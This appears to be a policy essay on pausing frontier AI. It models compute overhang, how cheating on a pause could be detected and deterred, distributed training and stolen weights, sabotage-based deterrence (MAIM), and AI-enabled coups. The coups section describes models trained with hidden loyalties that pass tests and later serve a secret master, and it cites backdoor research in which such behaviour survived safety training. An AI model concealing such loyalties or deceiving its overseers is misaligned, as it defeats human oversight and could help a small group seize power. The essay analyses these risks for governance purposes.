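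Gan's model makes it possible to estimate how large this effect might be. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months. Because more chips bring diminishing returns, quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its pace. If development pauses at the start of this period for P months while chips continue to accumulate, the remaining work takes:

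months after restart = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2^(P/12))

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Time needed after restart | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 1 times | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 60 months | 1,024 times | 1 month | 43 months |

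A one-year pause therefore delays the result by only about five months, and a five-year pause compresses the most dangerous 18 months into one month. The last row is an extreme case, since nobody could keep doubling the world's compute every six months for that long. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, compute would still grow about 119-fold in five years. Better algorithms found during the pause would make the jump at its end larger.

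So the objection is sound against a pause that covers only training, but much weaker if the rules also cover the restart. If regulators let development resume but held the compute used for capabilities research at its pre-pause level, the work would take about 32 months in the same model, longer than if nobody had paused. Companies could use the extra chips for customers and safety research. Governments could also limit chip production during the pause, as MIRI's draft allows, although that would cost the industry more and make existing services scarcer.

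Both remedies need enforcement after the pause officially ends, when companies will be most eager to use their new chips. Inspectors would have to distinguish capabilities research from other work on the same machines, which they can't yet do reliably.

#### Benefits come later

AI might help cure diseases, so every year of delay could mean some people die who would otherwise have lived. OpenAI also points to new businesses, faster scientific discovery and better defence against cyberattacks. It says building smarter AI is "imperative".

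A narrow scope reduces these losses. In September OpenAI's customers kept the models they had, and a government could also allow training for particular purposes, such as medicine. People lose the difference between today's models and the ones they would have had. This difference is small over four weeks but could be very large over five years, and a safer restart does not compensate the people who lose most, such as those with an incurable illness.

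How much that should count against a pause depends on how dangerous unrestricted development is. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that it carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and assumes that a year's pause with continued safety research would reduce this to 40 per cent. On those figures, a year's delay is clearly worth it. If the chance were one in 1,000 and a year of research cut that by a tenth, the pause would prevent a catastrophe in only one case in 10,000, and the delayed cures would weigh much more heavily. Gan's figures are illustrative assumptions, and Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is no better established.

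A year's pause also reduces the danger only if researchers learn something useful during it, and some of what they need to know may come only from studying stronger models. This is a reason to build models in steps and pause between them, as both Plan A and OpenAI's shared limits would do, but it is a poor argument for never pausing.

#### Less careful developers catch up

When a leading company stops, its competitors keep going. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and other American companies are even closer to the leader. If the most careful developers pause, the least careful may be the first to build the most dangerous systems.

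A follower slows down once the leader stops, however, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader. In Gan's example, a country six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress this way. It has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The model describes countries, but the 4.4-month figure is probably the better guide to rivalry between large American companies. On either figure, a leader could pause for two to six weeks without losing its lead, while a company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose it.

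In the same model, requiring developers to wait before using new AI models for research lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI but raises the total risk if the other country keeps racing. The wait slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to rely on Amodei's 60 to 90 days without some agreement with China or effective limits on its compute.

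One answer from supporters of a slowdown is to slow the competitors who are behind as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including the chip bills before Congress, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But this gains only months, and Lifland thinks safety may need many years.

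The other answer is for the United States and China to pause together, so that neither has to give up its position. President Trump has shown little interest, saying after OpenAI's September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His wish to stay ahead of China would be less of an obstacle if China stopped at the same time, but each government would have to be confident that it could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

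## Detecting and answering a secret breach

Governments that pause AI together must be able to discover a breach, agree that it matters and act on it before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. The US government applied much the same test to the planned START nuclear treaty in 1989. Gan notes that it separated the tasks of collecting information, judging how much any cheating mattered and responding in time. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for a return to forbidden work, whether secret or open. The response window is the time during which the other parties can still answer a breakout.

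### How the window shrinks

Suppose that the leader and the follower in Gan's model, who are six months apart, agree to pause but keep building data centres. With K₀ as the compute at the start and t as the number of months since then, compute still doubles every six months:

compute = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period the model covers to 1 at its end, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month it grows by

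growth in F = φ(F) × √(x × compute)

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is. Productivity rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, because better AI systems help researchers more. During the pause x is zero, so F stays constant while unused compute accumulates.

A follower that cheats can do its own research and also copy what the leader already knows:

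growth in follower's F = own research + 0.106 × gap

Copying closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At the start the gap is about 0.058, so copying adds 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research only 0.0014. If the follower's own research stayed at a constant speed a, it would catch the halted leader after

months to catch up = ln(1 + 0.106 × gap ÷ a) ÷ 0.106

That comes to about 16 months. In the full model research speeds up along the way, which gives the 12 months mentioned earlier.

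If the follower honours the pause for 24 months and then cheats, it catches up in 5.74 months. The gap is the same, but compute has grown 16-fold, so the follower's own research starts out four times as fast. An inspector who compared the two countries' best models over those two years would have seen no change, although the response window had shrunk by more than half.

#### When cheating pays

Gan gives each outcome a value for each country. If both pause, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. With p as the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth on average

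3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

This falls below 2.5, the value of complying, once p exceeds about 32 per cent. More monitoring raises p, but a shorter window leaves less time for it to work. Under Gan's assumptions, enough monitoring to reach 32 per cent costs each country 10.34 divided by the window in months. A country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it won't spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. The window therefore has to be at least 10.34 ÷ 1.5, or 6.89 months.

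| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two governments could still deter cheating, but each would rather race than do what deterrence requires.

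#### How much depends on the assumptions

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never holds |
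| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never holds |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable. Month 31.8 is where the calculation stops, not when cooperation fails. The pause in the example ends after 36 months, so a country that began cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the scheduled restart.

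Equal rivals are a harder case because neither has a gap to close, so whoever cheats is immediately ahead. The outcome then depends on how long a lead has to be before it is decisive, which nobody knows. Cheaper monitoring matters most here. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin with a follower that had as much compute as the leader.

Gan chose the value of each outcome, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for answering a breakout by the leader. He says the values he assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the figures in months are worth little as forecasts. The model is more reliable in showing that the response window shrinks if compute keeps growing during a pause. The window would shrink more slowly at the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year than at the fourfold rate in the example. A cap on chip production, which MIRI's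 draft allows, could nearly stop the shrinking, though secret improvements in algorithms would still shorten the window.

The model's standard for deterrence is also low. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of success. To cut that to 10 per cent, even with a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Governments that believe a breakout could be fatal would be unlikely to accept a 68 per cent chance that one succeeds. However, overtaking a halted leader may not be decisive. In Gan's example, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, so the breakout benefits the follower only if it can use a temporary lead.

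The threat to restart is also less credible if racing is likely to end in catastrophe. When Gan replaces his mild risk figures with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader at first prefers to wait rather than respond to a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. An agreement would be much stronger if its members could stop a cheater without joining the race.

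### Routes to a breach

The most obvious way to breach an agreement secretly is to hide a data centre. If a country starts building one after the agreement, the others have many months of warning, because they can watch for construction, power lines and deliveries of chips. They have much less warning if the country hid a stock of chips beforehand. By the earlier estimate, a hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips could match the largest known training run in 36 days if they all worked in one place, but a cheating state would probably have to divide the work between sites to conceal it.

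#### Training over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many independent people contribute their own machines. Policymakers often confuse the two. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down.

Most of the public evidence comes from decentralised projects. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Participants compressed the corrections they exchanged more than 146-fold and could join or leave at any time. The model performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used weaker hardware. They trained a model with 8.6 billion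 weights over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, and no participant held the whole model. Training was 63 per cent as efficient as on an ordinary H100 cluster.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, the smaller model took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the level at which MIRI would require monitoring. The larger one took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half of MIRI's general limit and roughly 1/2,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

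Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that decentralized training projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. It still judged them unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. But a government could supply the chips itself, and the paper found that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale.

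Spreading the run over many sites would slow it down, though. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, spreading a run over eight sites reduced performance as much as cutting its compute by a third. A rough extrapolation suggests that a run over 10,000 sites would need six times the compute. On those figures, the 36-day run would take about eight weeks over eight sites and seven months over 10,000. Scattering the chips would therefore make a cheat harder to detect, but it would also give the other side more time to find them.

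MIRI's draft requires owners to register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but someone could link thousands of smaller ones. The draft already forbade this, but an owner caught with one small site could deny that it was part of a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a second limit, so that owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. In its simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of a hidden frontier-scale network and forces the owner to use five times as many sites. A follow-up paper, MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), still treats distributed training as a serious challenge to any rule that relies on large, visible data centres.

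Tens of thousands of sites would also need technicians, and MIRI thinks it impossible to guarantee that no technician would reveal the secret. This argument is persuasive if a company is hiding the machines, but less so if a state is, because a state could put them on military bases.

#### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a finished model doesn't have to train one, and so catches up with its owner in the time it takes to move the files. Nobody can make the thief give the files back, so the owner can only respond to what the thief does next.

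In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader, as better security might, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, lengthens it only to 13.3. The comparison ignores the cost of each measure, but it suggests that a government planning a pause should spend heavily on protecting weights and research secrets, as well as on counting chips.

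*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States also commit in advance to specific responses to the theft of model weights, such as economic sanctions. Officials would keep the detailed plan mostly classified and publish a shorter, less specific warning. This policy could deter a government that fears sanctions, provided investigators can show who took the weights, but it is unlikely to deter one that expects the stolen model to make it much stronger.

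### The arms-control record

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially did civilian research. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia admitted it in 1992. AI poses the same problem because it also has both civilian and military uses.

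The main difficulty with North Korea was responding to the breach rather than detecting it. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Other governments had 45 months between the announcement and the test, but a long response window helps little if every effective response is too dangerous to use. They negotiated, but an attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and the Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. MIRI calls those sanctions a good example of how the world can treat a country that breaks such norms. They made North Korea poorer, but it kept its weapons.

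Verification worked much better under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each side's inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles and kept a permanent post outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty banned a whole class of missile, so even one found after the deadline would have been a violation. AI chips have too many lawful uses for a rule that simple. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

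In 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. The delay did little harm because the radar took so long to build. A secret AI training run would leave less time to respond, since it can finish before diplomats even meet.

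### From warnings to sabotage

MIRI describes a ladder of responses for its proposed agreement, beginning with diplomatic and economic pressure and ending with the destruction of hardware.

| Response | What it can achieve | Weakness against a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and demand for inspection | Clears up a mistake, or gives the accused a way to back down | A guilty country can use the time to finish |
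| Refusing chips and chipmaking equipment | Stops the project from growing | Chips already delivered keep working for years |
| Trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans | Make cheating expensive | Slow, and weaker against a large economy |
| Cyberattack on the project | Interrupts training quickly | The developer may repair the damage |
| Seizing, disabling or destroying hardware | Can end a project at a known site | Could start a war |

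When a breach must be answered within a few months, the safest responses are too slow and the faster ones are dangerous. Economic pressure works best for keeping third countries in the agreement. Most countries with many AI chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both, and would lose a great deal if the two imposed sanctions together. If one of the two cheated, the other would lose much of that leverage, and its sanctions would also hurt its own economy.

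MIRI would apply the same escalating responses to countries that had never signed, since their projects would be just as dangerous. But a government that had never agreed to the limits would probably regard a raid on its data centres as aggression, and many other governments might agree.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy based on the upper part of this ladder. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. If every state expects this, none can count on winning a race, and each has a reason to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction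 of the nuclear age.

States would begin by spying on each other's projects. If a rival came too close to dominance, the others would move from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and perhaps to broader hostilities. Under this strategy, governments would explain these steps to each other in advance, avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a race to dominance, and gradually replace espionage with agreed inspections. The basic version of the strategy needs no treaty, unlike a joint pause.

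#### Where is the red line?

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objects that states would not know when to strike. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. But AI takes over research gradually, so a country could advance in small steps, none of which clearly justified an attack. Abecassis also finds the argument about inspections circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

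Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Talks could make a vague line clearer over time, and small acts of sabotage could warn a rival that it had gone too far. They answer the worry that automated research might produce superintelligence within weeks by saying that most projections allow months or years.

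The comparison with cyberattacks is weak, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, while faster AI progress is hard to measure even from inside a company. METR, working inside Anthropic with its help, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge a similar question from outside, with a war at stake.

#### Can sabotage stop a project?

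Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay an AI project. Developers save their work regularly and can go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped either, though he admits that the sample was small.

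Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have poor security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government could protect its project against all this, but doing so would slow the project down and reveal the government's intentions. This argument is good for today's giant data centres, but it is less convincing for a training run spread over thousands of small sites, and it doesn't help at all once someone has copied the weights.

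Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more basic problem with the incentives. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or continues until a rival wrecks it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would grow more severe if the country persisted, and that slowing a reckless project is useful even if the threat fails to prevent it. The RAND objection still seems right about sabotage on its own. In Gan's game, a country that cheats has something to lose, because the joint pause is worth more to it than the race. A threat to wreck a rival's project would therefore deter much better alongside an agreement that the rival wanted to keep.

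In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a bid for dominance would succeed in any case, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn those months into an overwhelming lead.

#### Would it start a war?

Destroying another country's data centre in peacetime would be a drastic step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime, and questions whether leaders would order such an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

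Nuclear deterrence also gives governments a reason to wait, since a country that can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to strike on suspicion alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that an AI race offers no such reason, because the winner might leave the loser unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on acting first rather than on retaliation, and say critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Their reply doesn't show that MAIM would be stable, because a state that must act before its rival finishes has to act on incomplete intelligence, and a false alarm could be disastrous.

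Their main reply is that the danger comes from the race itself. Governments would be tempted to attack a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone had written a doctrine, and clear warnings might at least prevent surprises. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees. It finds a risk of escalation both in an open race and under deterrence, though it says deterrence might also allow more time for safety research. But it expects that time to run out as better chips and algorithms make dangerous projects smaller.

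Some of the critics propose policies that would make sabotage less necessary. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, modeled on measures that steadied the Cold War. Resilience is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which works only if each side's AI projects stay exposed to attack.

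Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could then see a violation long before it led to a dangerous model, and could begin with slower and safer responses. But to gain this extra time, governments would have to forbid much harmless computing and delay some of AI's benefits.

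## Whether these systems spread or concentrate power

Power is concentrated when one or a few people, companies or governments can use AI to escape the checks others have on them. One company or country could become a runaway leader, so far ahead in AI that no other could resist it. Leaders could carry out a takeover from within, using AI to escape the citizens, courts and officials who can now stop them. An organisation that can find and stop secret AI projects, or the governments behind it, could also misuse that ability to gain such power. A system that prevents one of these may make another more likely.

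The scenario that gets the most attention is one state gaining a runaway lead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that seems about to dominate them through AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He adds that if AI did become strong enough to outweigh these factors, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the sabotage strategy as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence. These doubts are reasonable if the lead is a few months, but weaker if automated research turns it into a much larger one.

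### How AI could help someone seize a state

A ruler who wants to overstep the law needs other people to obey orders. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials, far fewer people could refuse.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, worked through this danger in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. They identify three mechanisms:

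- The head of an army, state or company replaces staff with AI systems that openly obey the head alone.
- Someone who can influence training gives a model a hidden loyalty. The model behaves normally in tests and serves its secret master when the chance comes. If it also helps design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A small group keeps the strongest models to itself and uses them to plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else has a comparable system.

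Davidson described three routes to power in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group…*. Conspirators could turn a country's armed forces against its government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their office. A private army would need factories and would be hard to hide, whereas an elected leader could begin with existing surveillance tools.

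Hidden loyalties are probably the hardest mechanism to detect. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave on a secret cue, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A chip registry or a power meter can't detect a hidden loyalty. Embedded evaluators might, if their contracts let them examine the training data and look for one.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much a company can do to prevent this kind of misuse. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic won a US defence contract in July 2025 while ruling out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Both would be useful in a takeover. In early 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop these conditions, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president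 directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign competitors. Anthropic sued, saying the designation would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks. Those companies may have set their own limits, but a government that can punish one supplier and turn to eight others has little to fear from a refusal. Nobody elected these companies, so giving them more power over the army's AI would not be a good answer either.

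### Who gains from each system

| System | Who gains most | Runaway leader | Takeover from within | Danger from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led pacing | Today's leading companies | Less likely among those that join | Little change | Small, since evaluators can't give orders |
| National licensing agency | The government that runs it | Less likely for companies, no change for countries | More likely if courts are weak | Moderate |
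| US–China council | The two governments | Less likely between them, but both stay ahead of everyone else | Less likely through future AI, more likely through new police powers | Moderate, since each can block the other |
| Single joint laboratory | Its host and largest funders | Less likely, unless someone has a secret project | Less likely, unless the host seizes it | Greatest |
| Chip off-switches | Whoever holds the keys | Depends on the keys | Depends on the keys | Great if one government holds them |

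Company-led pacing does little to prevent exclusive access. A company that delays a release still has the model, and its leaders can use it before outsiders know what it can do. Evaluators embedded in the company at least give outsiders a chance to find out.

A licensing agency can make access to advanced AI more exclusive. If it blocks a model's release but not its internal use, the company can still use the model and the government may get access, but no one else can use it. The Commerce Department's June order showed that officials can decide who may use a model without publishing their reasons. A law meant to spread power would therefore have to cover internal use by both the company and the government.

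The American and Chinese governments would each have good reason to stop the other's secret training runs, but much less reason to object if the other used AI to control its own citizens. In a joint laboratory, a hidden loyalty in the only frontier model would affect every member. If a director or the host country's army captured the laboratory, nobody else would have a comparable system with which to resist.

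Off-switches on AI chips could help or hinder a takeover. If a general seized power in a country whose chips needed licences signed by several foreign governments, those governments could stop renewing them. If the general alone held the signing keys, he could shut down his opponents' chips and keep his own running.

### MIRI's concession

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse parts of their proposed agreement, such as the centralised AI facilities, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They think the present course is much worse. If a private company, perhaps with government partners, built a superintelligence that did what it was told, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and the public might have no way to take back that power. The agreement would prevent anyone from building such a system until governments had set up institutions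 to handle it. World leaders could also require progress on the concentration of power before lifting the halt.

This argument is in tension with MIRI's expectation that a superintelligence built with today's methods would escape everyone's control. The comparison matters most to people who are more hopeful than MIRI about alignment. For them it is strong, because an obedient superintelligence would give its owner unrivalled power.

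The argument is weaker against takeovers that don't need superintelligence. The agreement leaves existing models available, so a government could use them for surveillance while also tracking researchers, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

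### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, tries to deal with all three dangers together. It would put most of the world's frontier compute under one international organisation, while every member state kept its own means of watching and stopping what happened there.

The proposal assumes that giving countries equally good AI would not stop them from racing. Each would still fear that the others were using their AI more aggressively to automate factories, research and armies. Governments that kept people in charge of decisions would fall behind, so they would be tempted to hand those decisions to AI. A state that no longer needed its citizens' work, taxes or military service would also have less reason to listen to them, as in some countries that live off oil. On this view, a race between states makes takeovers from within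 more likely.

#### One organisation and a few sites

The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would begin with the largest existing training centres and gradually merge them into a few sites. Research above a compute threshold could take place only there, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. The organisation would track chips from the factory, monitor everything its AI systems exchanged with the outside world, and share the technology they produced with all members.

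It could use the most advanced systems itself only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Members would get computing time for approved uses, with quotas based on population and need. As conditions became more stable, they would regain control over more of the computing used to run AI.

The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Governments could block some of the Authority's decisions through a council of ministers, and an assembly could dismiss the Authority. France proposed the Community in May 1950, and its institutions were working only 27 months later, in August 1952.

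#### Who could stop whom

The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing in general. Each step would require more votes.

Members would have three ways to stop the organisation or one another. A large enough minority could vote for a pause. A minority (the proposal gives 30 per cent as an example) could also shut down chips with remote off-switches. In an extreme case, a state with the right weapons could bomb a site without asking anyone. The sites would be far from cities, so a strike would kill few people.

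This is a better check than a single joint laboratory would have, because a director who captured the organisation would still face governments that could turn off its chips. Keeping the chips in a few places also helps meet a condition MIRI identified for deterrence by sabotage, that states can see AI progress and interrupt it in a way that prevents more dangerous systems.

But a minority with the power to shut down a tyrant's chips could also shut down anyone else's. In a 90-member organisation with one vote per member, the European Union's 27 countries could order a shutdown by themselves. If all 193 members of the United Nations joined, a shutdown would take 58 votes, four more than African countries have. Once hospitals, banks and armies depended on those chips, a bloc could demand money or political concessions for leaving them on. A higher threshold, perhaps even above half, would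 make blackmail harder, but a smaller group of states could then shield a dangerous project by refusing to vote for a shutdown.

States differ much more in their power to bomb data centres than in their voting power. France could threaten a data centre in Nevada, but Luxembourg could not. A few heavily armed states would in effect have a veto that no vote could override, and they could use it to prevent tyranny but also to demand more computing time.

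The members' power to stop the organisation might also weaken. The organisation would have the best AI in the world, and anyone who took control of it could use that AI to find flaws in the off-switches or copy the models to another site. Governments would therefore have to act early, on uncertain evidence.

Citizens would get less protection than governments. The organisation could refuse to approve AI for domestic repression, but its members would include governments that repress their own citizens. Less competition between states would remove one reason for leaders to disempower people, but a leader who wants more power would still have a reason to do so.

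The Coal and Steel Community's history suggests another problem, which is that national governments that restrain an executive can also stop it from acting in a crisis. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the High Authority asked for emergency powers over production that existed for this kind of crisis, and the ministers refused.

A safer version of the strategy would let a minority halt training, but not halt the AI that hospitals and other basic services use. The halt could lapse after two weeks unless a majority confirmed it.

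#### Pressing others to join

Under the strategy, France, Britain or other willing states would found a coalition open to all. France and Britain would also make their nuclear forces more resistant to AI-assisted attack, and the coalition would announce, in deliberately vague terms, what kind of AI development would lead it to intervene. If other pressure failed, intervention could extend to missile strikes on data centres.

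In support, the proposal cites Ukraine's strikes inside Russia, which have not provoked a nuclear response. The comparison is weak, because those two countries were already at war, whereas a French strike on an American data centre could start one. Even the proposal's author is uncertain whether the overall approach would do more good than harm. A coalition could try the organisation's voting rules and shared computing on a small scale without making any threats.

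### The charge of self-interest

A company that leads a race has a reason to want everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they hindered its business. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf also writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

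Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without the government behind them. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineer at the next desk will eventually apply for the engineer's job, and that one paid equally well by Anthropic's investors isn't independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

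Fudan University points to the timing of Anthropic's call for the option of a pause on 4 June. The company had raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially for a share sale on 1 June, and it released Fable 5 on 9 June. When Anthropic warned about self-improving AI, it was also telling investors how capable its models were. David Sacks accused the company of seeking government intervention to protect its position against cheaper open models. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or slow its rivals while it developed its own models. Altman had earlier called the company's approach "fear-based marketing".

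Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, bending rules to suit the companies they govern. He answered that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". Some of its conduct supports him. Anthropic postponed a major training run by at least six weeks, recommends a compute threshold that it expects to cover more of its own models than of most competitors', and refused the Pentagon's terms at a heavy cost.

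A rule's effect matters more than its proposer's motive. A cap on capabilities lets followers catch up, so the leader would gradually lose its advantage. A licence or an audit is more likely to protect the leader, because a newcomer has to pay similar fixed costs out of a smaller income. Applying these requirements only above a high compute threshold limits this effect. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million, and a company that can afford that can probably afford an audit too. Karpf is still right that AI companies shouldn't write their own rules or choose who checks them, however good their intentions.

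#### Competition as a safeguard

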